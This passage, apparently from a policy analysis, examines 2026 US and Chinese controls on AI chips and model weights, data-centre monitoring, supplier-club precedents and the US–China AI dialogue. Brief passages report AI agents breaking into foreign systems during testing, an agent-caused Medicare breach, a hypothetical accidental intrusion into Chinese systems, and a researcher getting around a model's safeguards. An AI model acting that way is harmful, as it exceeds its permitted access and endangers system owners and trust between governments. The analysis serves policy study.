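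The Malaysian government did not challenge Washington's right to make the rule. "We will comply," the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November. A week earlier, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had told data centres to follow the American restrictions, which he said would give investors clear direction, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. But he also said "we cannot simply accuse" and asked for evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips.

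Malaysia had been moving in this direction since at least March 2025, when its then trade minister said that Washington wanted it to make sure servers reached the right data centres (Taipei Times, 2025). In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of its own licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips. On 12 November, a week before the American rule took effect, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

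Malaysia's planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty would cover only chips under American export control. Malaysia would be exercising jurisdiction over its own territory, as network sovereignty requires, but the scope of its law would change whenever the United States changed its export control list. The ministry also admitted that it did not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers. An analyst explained that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. American suppliers may therefore learn who uses Malaysia's data centres before the Malaysian government does.

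### The same equipment under a treaty

A treaty could use much of the same technology, but it would differ mainly in who agrees to the monitoring and who controls the results. Signed replies could help an international agency confirm that declared chips had stayed where a state said they were, and customer records could help it find unreported training. The Chinese fear of hidden functions would remain, so the parties would still want verification hardware that both sides trusted.

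| | Monitoring attached to a sale | Monitoring under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Foreign users of American chips | Similar sites in every member state |
| Who consents | The buyer | The state |
| Who gets the data | The seller, and BIS if it asks | An agency, within agreed limits |
| Who can change the terms | The United States | The parties together |

The buyer's consent has limited legal effect. A Malaysian company can promise Nvidia that it will disclose its customers, and can install location software, but it can't authorise American officials to act on Malaysian territory. Under the *Lotus* rule, only the Malaysian state can do that. BIS stays within the rule if it only collects reports from suppliers and refuses licences. If American officials operated the location checks themselves, or ordered Nvidia to use them to switch off chips in Johor, Malaysia would have a much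 stronger complaint.

Under a 2004 understanding between the United States and China, American export-control officers can visit Chinese buyers to check that controlled goods are where they should be. China's commerce ministry arranges and attends the visits. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security can't complete these checks, it can put the buyer on an "Unverified List", which makes further purchases harder. In August 2023 it removed 27 Chinese companies from the list after successful checks. The visits have often been slow and are not reciprocal, but they show that Beijing can accept American officials on a Chinese customer's premises when its own officials are present.

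### Can the buyer refuse?

American officials can argue that buyers accept the terms freely. Nobody has a right to an Nvidia chip, and a country that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere or build its own. The *Nicaragua* judgment's treatment of trade embargoes supports part of this argument. A buyer who knows that the chip will report its location and buys it anyway has weak grounds to complain about spying.

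This argument works for future sales. It is much weaker for chips installed before 19 November 2026, because those chips are now subject to conditions that did not exist, or that BIS had not explained, when the buyers paid for them. BIS can reply that its regulations always apply to American technology abroad and that buyers knew the regulations could change, but agreeing in advance to whatever terms the seller's government may later set is a very weak form of consent.

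China and other importing countries argue that dependence leaves them no real choice. The objection to superior technology in China's 2021 paper applies directly here. According to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, a Southeast Asian country that enables diversion could lose access to advanced American technology and scare off other investors. Faced with penalties that large, a government may comply with a rule it considers unjustified.

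The strength of this argument depends on the country. China has shown that it can refuse foreign chips. In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, the CAC told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market. This left them more dependent on Chinese chips, which were slower and scarcer, but China has a chip industry that benefits when foreign chips become less attractive. Malaysia has no comparable alternative. It could buy Chinese chips, but in smaller numbers and at the risk of losing the American companies that dominate its large cloud centres.

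Malaysia's planned law could improve the country's position if Parliament passes it. The government could collect the chip counts itself and run the servers that time the chips' replies, then tell Washington only whether a declared chip was still in the country. The United States would have to trust Malaysian officials more than it does now, but BIS says it will consider each country's own enforcement when it reviews licences. Malaysia would know what information it was handing over, but it would still have no right to the same information about chips in American data centres.

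## Who decides whether model weights may leave a country?

A developer that sends a copy of its weights abroad still has the original, whereas a chip can be in only one country at a time. Even a model as large as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fits on one hard drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026).

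Nobody can recall model weights once other people have copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Meta could ask websites to remove the file but couldn't delete the copies people had downloaded.

A foreigner can also use a model whose weights never leave the developer's country. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and the user sends questions over the internet and receives answers. With enough answers, a competitor can train a new model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. American officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that they accuse of distilling American models. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, replied that Washington was punishing Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

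A developer can offer a model abroad in four ways, which differ in how much control it keeps. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and the developer keeps almost no control. If it licenses them to a foreign company, the contract can forbid further copying, but the developer must trust the customer to obey. If it hosts the model on its own servers abroad, it still decides who uses the model, though a thief or the local authorities could gain access to the weights. If it offers only online access, the weights stay in its own country and it can end the service at any time.

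### An American control that nobody enforced

In January 2025 BIS put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list under the number 4E091. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning (Mondaq, 2025). Exporters needed a licence for every country, and BIS would normally refuse one for exports to countries outside a short list of allies (Mondaq, 2025).

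BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful published model, since there was little point in withholding a model when foreigners could download a stronger one. Anyone could therefore raise the American threshold by publishing a more powerful model. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported closed models below that level without a licence. Because BIS measured strength by compute alone, a badly trained model would have raised the threshold as much as a good one.

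The control also covered weights that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to American export law. An Indian company that trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil. But when BIS issued the rule, it did not think any existing model met the criteria.

The control never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. But it left the text in the regulations, and the National Law Review warned in July 2026 that officials could revive the control on weights by enforcing it again, without notice or public comment. According to Holland & Knight, BIS deleted 4E091, along with its claim over weights trained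 abroad, in the November 2026 rule on remote computing.

### How Washington stopped two models by letter

By then the Commerce Department had found a faster way to restrict foreign access to a model. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company had released days earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter placed both models under export controls everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. The controls covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

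Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials heard about it through Amazon's chief executive. Officials feared that attackers could use the method to make the model find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months.

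Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. An online service can usually tell roughly where users are, but not their citizenship. The company complied but objected that the flaw was narrow. It said new model releases would essentially stop if the government treated the whole industry this way, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

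On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, after his earlier decision had kept it from users in every country for nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions later that month. The government published neither letter in the Federal Register, its official journal.

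### Is an answer from a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026). One was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

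Both grounds depend on an export taking place, but BIS told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a company does not export anything by letting foreigners use a program on its servers, as long as they receive no controlled technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress would also have had no reason to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this authority.

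The rule on military intelligence fits the June letter particularly poorly, because the rule names specific countries and the letter restricted every foreigner, including those in allied countries. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike the order down as beyond the government's powers.

Reddie argues more generally that export controls assume an item moves from one jurisdiction to another, whereas the weights of Mythos 5 stayed in the United States and only access to the model's abilities crossed the border. If BIS can license that access, it could also claim authority over many ordinary cloud services with foreign users.

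The government has a better argument than the one it seems to have used. When a model writes working attack code for someone in another country, software crosses the border. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that Commerce may have been targeting such output rather than AI models in general. Distillation also helps the government's case a little, because a foreign competitor can extract some of a model's abilities through its answers. But the argument about attack code doesn't justify controls on other uses, such as a Canadian law firm using Fable 5 to summarise contracts.

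American law is most lenient towards publication, even though it is the one act that nobody can undo. The export regulations generally don't cover published technology, so a developer can put its weights online without a licence, whereas Anthropic needed one to let a Canadian use Fable 5. Reddie explains that no government can contain a model once it is public. That justifies not chasing the copies, but it doesn't justify failing to check the model before publication.

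Any American rule requiring such a check would probably face a free-speech lawsuit. In 1999 a federal appeals court held, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Weights would be harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way programmers read code.

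### China's three thresholds

China has so far moved more slowly and more publicly. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, in Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Companies can export restricted technologies with a licence. Comments closed on 15 November, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 20 November.

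Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including the weights, if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights), or ranked among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not yet cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest released ones at about 2 × 10²⁵. But four Chinese models already exceed two trillion parameters. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name suggests that it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The ministries therefore needed a second threshold to control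 today's Chinese models.

A developer could evade the parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion, but the industry is moving toward larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

The top-ten condition is the broadest and the vaguest. ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking, and that a model can qualify through its overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety or training efficiency. A mediocre model could therefore need a licence because it is widely used. Unlike a fixed compute limit, a ranking doesn't have to be revised as algorithms improve. But there will always be a top ten, even if none of those models is dangerous, and a model that helps hackers remains just as dangerous if it falls out of the ranking.

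### What the training data can do to a licence

China's draft also sets conditions based on training data, separate from those on size and ranking. It would ban the export of models trained on core data, including models that developers offer as a service. Models trained on important data, the less sensitive category, would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the licence requirement could apply even if the data never left China.

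A developer could escape the rule on important data by showing that the data were legally available to the public. It could also escape the rule by showing that it had taken the necessary security measures and that the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, had not substantially improved core research abilities in the field concerned, and would not reappear in the model's output. The 0.1% limit is looser than it sounds, because for a model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B was, it would allow 15.6 billion tokens, enough to fill about 100,000 books.

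Officials would need the developer's training records to check that share, because they could not determine it from the weights. A treaty inspector would ask for the same records. If China enforces this condition seriously, its regulators will have to learn how to audit a training run.

### Open models, with an automatic licence

The ministries propose to exempt AI technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. A new open release of a restricted model would count as an export, but the commerce ministry promises an automatic licence once the release is registered, according to Global Times. It promises similar treatment for Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad or do joint research using foreign resources. Akin notes that the ministry has not yet released all the details. The automatic licences are only for restricted technologies,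 so a developer that trained a new model on core data could not use one to publish it.

China has restricted publication more harshly for rare-earth technology than for AI. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced penalties for anyone who made controlled rare-earth technology public without permission (MOFCOM, 2025). China suspended the notice the following month during a trade truce with the United States, but it shows that Chinese officials know how to treat publication as an export and chose a gentler rule for AI.

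That choice suits China's interests. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers won trust and users around the world by publishing their weights, though they gave up some revenue. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in mid-2026. A strict licensing system would sacrifice much of that influence. But an automatic licence still gives the ministry a list of planned releases and a procedure it could later tighten.

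### What is already in force

Since 16 October, the only requirement in force has been to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way on that date. A developer must tell the commerce ministry the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license.

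The announcement does not list publication among the acts that require registration. But the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk interprets as a possible reference to open releases. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If so, the procedure took less than a week. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in making it look easy, and these were two of China's best-known developers.

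Companies must also register when a foreigner takes over the owner of listed technology in China. ChinaTalk traces this rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after the Chinese authorities reviewed it. Under the draft, a similar sale could need an export licence, and ChinaTalk concludes that a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving abroad. That conclusion may be too broad, because the announcement refers to technology in China. A company that had moved all its technology to Singapore before October might argue that it had none left in China to export.

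By November, developers had already changed how they released models. Ding and Anderson report in Business Standard that Alibaba presented the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. Ding and Anderson connect these changes to the draft, which would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The timing supports this explanation, but developers also faced other pressures. Z.AI had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, two months before the announcement. Alibaba could also earn more from a model that customers cannot download.

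### The two systems compared

The table shows how each system treats the four ways of offering a model abroad. It leaves out the general American restrictions on dealing with sanctioned countries and military users.

| | United States, after November 2026 | China, in force | China, if it adopts the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | No licence | Registration not explicitly required, but DeepSeek and MiniMax registered | Automatic licence for restricted models |
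| Licensing weights to a foreign company | No licence specific to AI weights | Registration | Licence |
| Hosting the model abroad | No licence specific to AI weights | Unclear if the owner stays the same | Licence, automatic on the company's own cloud |
| Offering online access | Free, unless Commerce sends the developer a letter | No registration named | Free |

The United States has intervened most forcefully against online access, while the Chinese draft would require an export licence to transfer a restricted model's weights but not to let foreigners use the model online. This partly reflects what their companies do, since the leading American models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open. It also reflects different fears, since Lutnick's letter was about what a foreigner might do with a model, whereas the Chinese draft's treatment of online use protects Chinese technology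 better than it prevents misuse.

In January 2025, the United States had a compute threshold of 10²⁶ for controlling exports of model weights, and China had none. China then proposed the same threshold, saying it had consulted international practice. A month after the proposal, the United States deleted its own threshold.

### What would an agreement add?

Neither the United States nor China can keep a type of model out of circulation alone. If Washington stops American companies from exporting models that are good at hacking, attackers can download a Chinese one, and Beijing has the same problem with American models. An agreement could add shared thresholds, a ban on transfers to countries that haven't joined, and a duty to tell the other parties about licences.

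A shared threshold would have to suit both the American and Chinese industries, which are built differently. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would exempt every released Chinese model. A limit of two trillion parameters would cover several of them, but American developers keep their parameter counts secret and would have to disclose them at least to their own government. Tests of dangerous abilities would be fairer. Both governments say they worry about AI that attacks critical computer systems, and China's draft already sets performance levels for tools that find software flaws. The two sides could agree on a set of hacking tests and require a licence for any model that passed them, whatever its size.

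Banning weight transfers to non-members would give countries a reason to join an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has barred members from selling some chemicals to non-members since 2000. But publishing weights transfers them to everyone, so an agreement that banned transfers to non-members would also have to ban open release above its threshold. China's government would find this very hard to accept because it has promised to support open models and to help developing countries build AI. A compromise could delay publication until tests showed that a model added little to what anyone could already download. The American exemption for models weaker than the best published one followed similar logic, though it compared models by compute instead of danger.

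Exchanging notices would be much easier. China already asks exporters to name the recipient, country and purpose, and it could share a summary. The United States could tell its partners when it restricts a model, which it did not do publicly in June. Partners could check part of this themselves, because anyone can see whether a model is available to download or use online. They would be unlikely to discover a private sale, because a file sent over an encrypted connection never passes through customs.

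### Lessons from two supplier clubs

Governments that export nuclear technology began coordinating their rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Before exporting listed nuclear equipment to a state that isn't a recognised nuclear power, members generally require international inspection of all its nuclear material. The buyer must also promise not to pass the equipment on without the same conditions. If one member refuses a sale of dual-use goods, the others are supposed to consult it before making essentially the same sale, so that the buyer can't just go to another supplier.

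The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not legally binding, and members have bent them. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, although India's military reactors remained closed to inspectors. China kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the group in 2004.

An AI version of nuclear export controls could cover nearly the whole supply through an agreement between two governments, since the National Law Review cites a count in which American and Chinese developers made all 50 of the top-ranked models. But enforcement would be much weaker. A reactor supplier can stop sending fuel and spare parts, which the buyer needs for decades, if the buyer breaks its promise. Once a buyer has a model's weights, it needs nothing more from the developer and could pass on a copy without anyone seeing. Online access is the nearest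 equivalent to continuing fuel supplies because the supplier can cut it off, so supplier states would have a good reason to prefer it to licensing weights.

The 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology, including software. Its 42 members agree on lists of items to control and report some of their refusals to one another, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, which would suit governments that guard their sovereignty. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. The members decide by consensus, and they have struggled to agree on additions to the lists since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement on some new technologies.

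In 2013, Wassenaar members added controls on tools for delivering "intrusion software", meaning programs that secretly take over a computer. Security researchers protested that the wording could stop them from telling foreign colleagues about flaws they had found, and members added exemptions for that work in 2017. A control on AI models that find software flaws would create the same problem, because defenders need those models too. Wassenaar also exempts software and technology in the public domain, so open models would remain uncontrolled if members added model weights to the list under the usual terms.

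### Does export control offend another state's sovereignty?

Under the doctrine of network sovereignty, a government may stop its own developers' model weights from leaving the country. China's draft relies on that power, as did the part of 4E091 that covered weights made in the United States.

China objected to the rule that created 4E091 as soon as it appeared in January 2025. Its commerce ministry accused the Biden administration of abusing export controls and of extending its "long-arm jurisdiction" to interfere in other countries' normal trade with China. The objection was strongest against the American claim over weights trained abroad. The Indian company in the earlier example would have trained its model in India with its own engineers and data, and the weights would have contained nothing American. The United States would still have claimed a say over which countries could receive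 them, because of the equipment used to train them.

The United States could reply that the company accepted American rules when it bought the chips. But the company, like a Malaysian data centre, can consent only for itself. India would not have agreed to let American officials decide what Indian developers may sell to Brazil.

China's own conduct weakens its objection. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the products' value. It suspended this rule too in the November truce, but the rule used the same method China had condemned in January. Announcement 48 is narrower because it covers technology leaving China and makes no general claim over models that foreigners train elsewhere.

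The American rule also raised the issue of sovereign equality by sorting countries into tiers, mainly for chips. The European Commission said this would have reduced dozens of them to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. China's draft contains the beginnings of a similar hierarchy, since the country's commerce ministry promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. Countries outside it would have reason to complain, as the Europeans did.

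An agreement could replace these one-sided claims with conditions that the importing state accepts, as buyers of nuclear equipment do. India could promise to license exports of any model above the shared threshold, and an Indian official would decide whether a model trained in Mumbai could go to Brazil. The United States would lose its veto, but a local regulator with legal power over the developer would enforce the conditions.

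In his June letter, Lutnick gave an American company an order about servers in the United States, so in form he stayed within his own jurisdiction, though he cut off users everywhere. President Macron of France complained about this power to turn off "the switch", but a foreign government has no sovereign right to keep an American online service running and could acquire one only by treaty. The parties might promise to give notice before cutting off a model that one another's hospitals or power companies rely on, except in emergencies. Lutnick would surely have called the Fable 5 flaw an emergency, so the parties would also have to agree on who could review that judgement afterwards.

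## What have governments said they would accept?

Governments would have to be willing to negotiate any duty to give notice before cutting off a model. As of early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into a frontier data centre. Most of the direct statements about checking compliance come from advisers, company executives and scholars, who cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

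### President Trump and his adviser

President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, according to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government. He prefers the term "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, and American documents now use it. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the term too, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese statements still refer to AI. An agreement would have to define whichever term it used. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and a rule limited to such AI might cover no existing model.

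At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations. These statements are consistent if he wants each government to regulate its own companies without an international body, which would leave little room for an international inspector. But in 2025 he offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, so he does not reject every kind of international verification.

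David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, told Fox News in September that checking Chinese compliance would be impossible, unlike checking Soviet compliance during the Cold War: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He also said China had "already rejected" slowing down the most advanced AI, as Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports.

Sacks is roughly right that states can't yet verify an agreement on what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues judged the same, though they thought five years of serious work could change that. His Cold War comparison is weaker, because the Soviet Union refused American inspectors for four decades before it accepted them. The inability to verify an agreement is also as good a reason to fund the missing research as to give up on an agreement. Sacks was talking about inspecting China, which would be very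 unlikely to agree unless its own inspectors could visit American sites, and he did not offer that.

The administration has accepted some outside scrutiny of American developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. An auditor could still help an international agreement, for example by confirming a developer's compute figures before the government passed them on. But a foreign government would want to know who had chosen and paid the auditor, and it could not rely on a company that was free to stop cooperating.

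### What if the evaluator in the laboratory were foreign?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay published on 12 September calling for slower AI development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Evaluators who work in a laboratory every day can learn things that a visiting inspector would miss. They can hear staff planning a training run, ask why a group of chips is missing from the training schedule, and test a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. This early access matters because the agents that broke into foreign systems in 2026 did so during internal tests and training.

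Amodei's proposal concerns safety evaluation rather than arms control, but a treaty could use the same arrangement with foreign evaluators. That would be more intrusive than the permanent monitoring under the INF Treaty, in which the Americans at Votkinsk stayed outside the factory and measured what came out. An embedded evaluator would sit among the engineers and could overhear information that no gateway or hash can protect.

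A foreign evaluator invited by a company would also need the host government's consent and the same exemptions from export-control and secrecy laws as a visiting inspector. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China, so it seems very unlikely that either would let a Chinese evaluator work in its offices.

Two milder versions seem more realistic. Evaluators from a third country could work in both American and Chinese laboratories, much as Saudi officials searched the *Yinhe* when China would not let Americans lead the search. Or each country could embed its own evaluators in its own laboratories, have them run an agreed set of tests and exchange the results. This would keep foreigners out, but each side would have to trust evaluators whom the other could pressure.

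According to Associated Press, Amodei's essay said that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales, but also that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He told CBS that the two countries might eventually agree on a speed limit for AI progress, though he expected this to be very difficult. If China accepted verification on these terms, it would open its laboratories to a rival that was still trying to keep it behind.

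### What China has and has not rejected

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the essay two days later, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The ministry was attacking the essay's tone and its hostility to China. It did not reject a slowdown or inspection in the words Associated Press quotes, so those words do not confirm Sacks's claim. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, was harsher and called Amodei's remarks a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

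The security ministry seems less welcoming. Its head, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that month that people could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security. He singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as able to turn software flaws into weapons against critical infrastructure. An official with those fears would probably treat an American inspector in a Chinese data centre as a spy, but he would also have reason to want someone to check what OpenAI and Anthropic were building.

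People close to the government have been more specific, though they do not speak for it:

- Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.
- Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state media, wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked equally well on its own companies.
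- Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the security ministry, has argued that the two countries can cooperate on safety without sharing model parameters.

Yuyuantantian's condition amounts to a demand for reciprocity, which a voluntary accord among six American companies would only weakly meet. Liu's condition is more useful to negotiators because it specifies what to protect. It would rule out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would give both governments copies of approved models. Network gateways that send out only hashes would satisfy it. The neutral data centre is a borderline case because it needs the weights to repeat a segment of training, although neither government would see them.

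No Chinese official or prominent scholar seems to have publicly accepted or rejected on-site inspection of AI data centres. This silence is weak evidence that China would refuse. China has accepted chemical weapons inspectors and American audit inspectors, and it has proposed that people should be able to monitor and trace AI. It also has little reason to make the first offer while the American president rejects international regulation.

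### What did Trump and Xi agree?

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but little happened over the summer. The first round took place in September during trade talks in the United States. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the dialogue fell under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

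AI safety therefore shares a negotiating channel with tariffs. The senior officials in that channel meet often and can reach both presidents. But either side can hold back the AI talks over an unrelated dispute, and trade negotiators have little experience designing inspections.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese announcement, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet. The announcement and the fact sheet match closely except for the name of the technology.

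On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list these topics.

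Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote computing took effect. Beijing had already threatened countermeasures against the rule. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He counted this among the trip's major achievements, but VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is vaguer and not specifically military. The United States had not published its own account of the meeting when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump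 As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared on 20 November.

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected, according to Bessent | Not listed |
| Human control | Agreed for major military operations, according to Bessent | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
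| Inspection, compute reporting or limits on training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The agenda therefore included notification and the exchange of practices but, as far as the public accounts show, not inspection. The military promise would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can see that an attack has happened but not whether an officer considered the computer's recommendation before pressing the button. The two sides set the next formal round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News.

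### What would go through the incident channel?

Neither government has defined an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by an AI or a market crash, and who will answer on each side. In the same article, researcher Christopher LaRoche illustrates the appeal of a channel with a hypothetical case. If an American company's agents accidentally entered sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack.

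Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would be likely to lead one government to notify the other. He told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

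The Medicare breach shows why Triolo's first step matters. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese portal, Washington might have had nothing to send through the channel until OpenAI chose to report the break-in, and OpenAI probably had no legal duty to do so. The breach would also fall below Chan's threshold, because it did not shut down a hospital. A lower threshold would produce many more alerts, but it would cover the incidents that one side could mistake for spying.

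An incident channel would intrude little on a state's network sovereignty, because its own officials decide what to send and no foreigner enters the network. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", which could even mean discussing incidents that are already public. Governments could easily agree to this, but it would verify almost nothing, since each could leave out whatever embarrassed it. A channel would help an inspection agreement mainly by creating offices in both capitals whose staff knew one another and could later exchange compute figures.

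Few scholars who follow the talks expect much more. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up.

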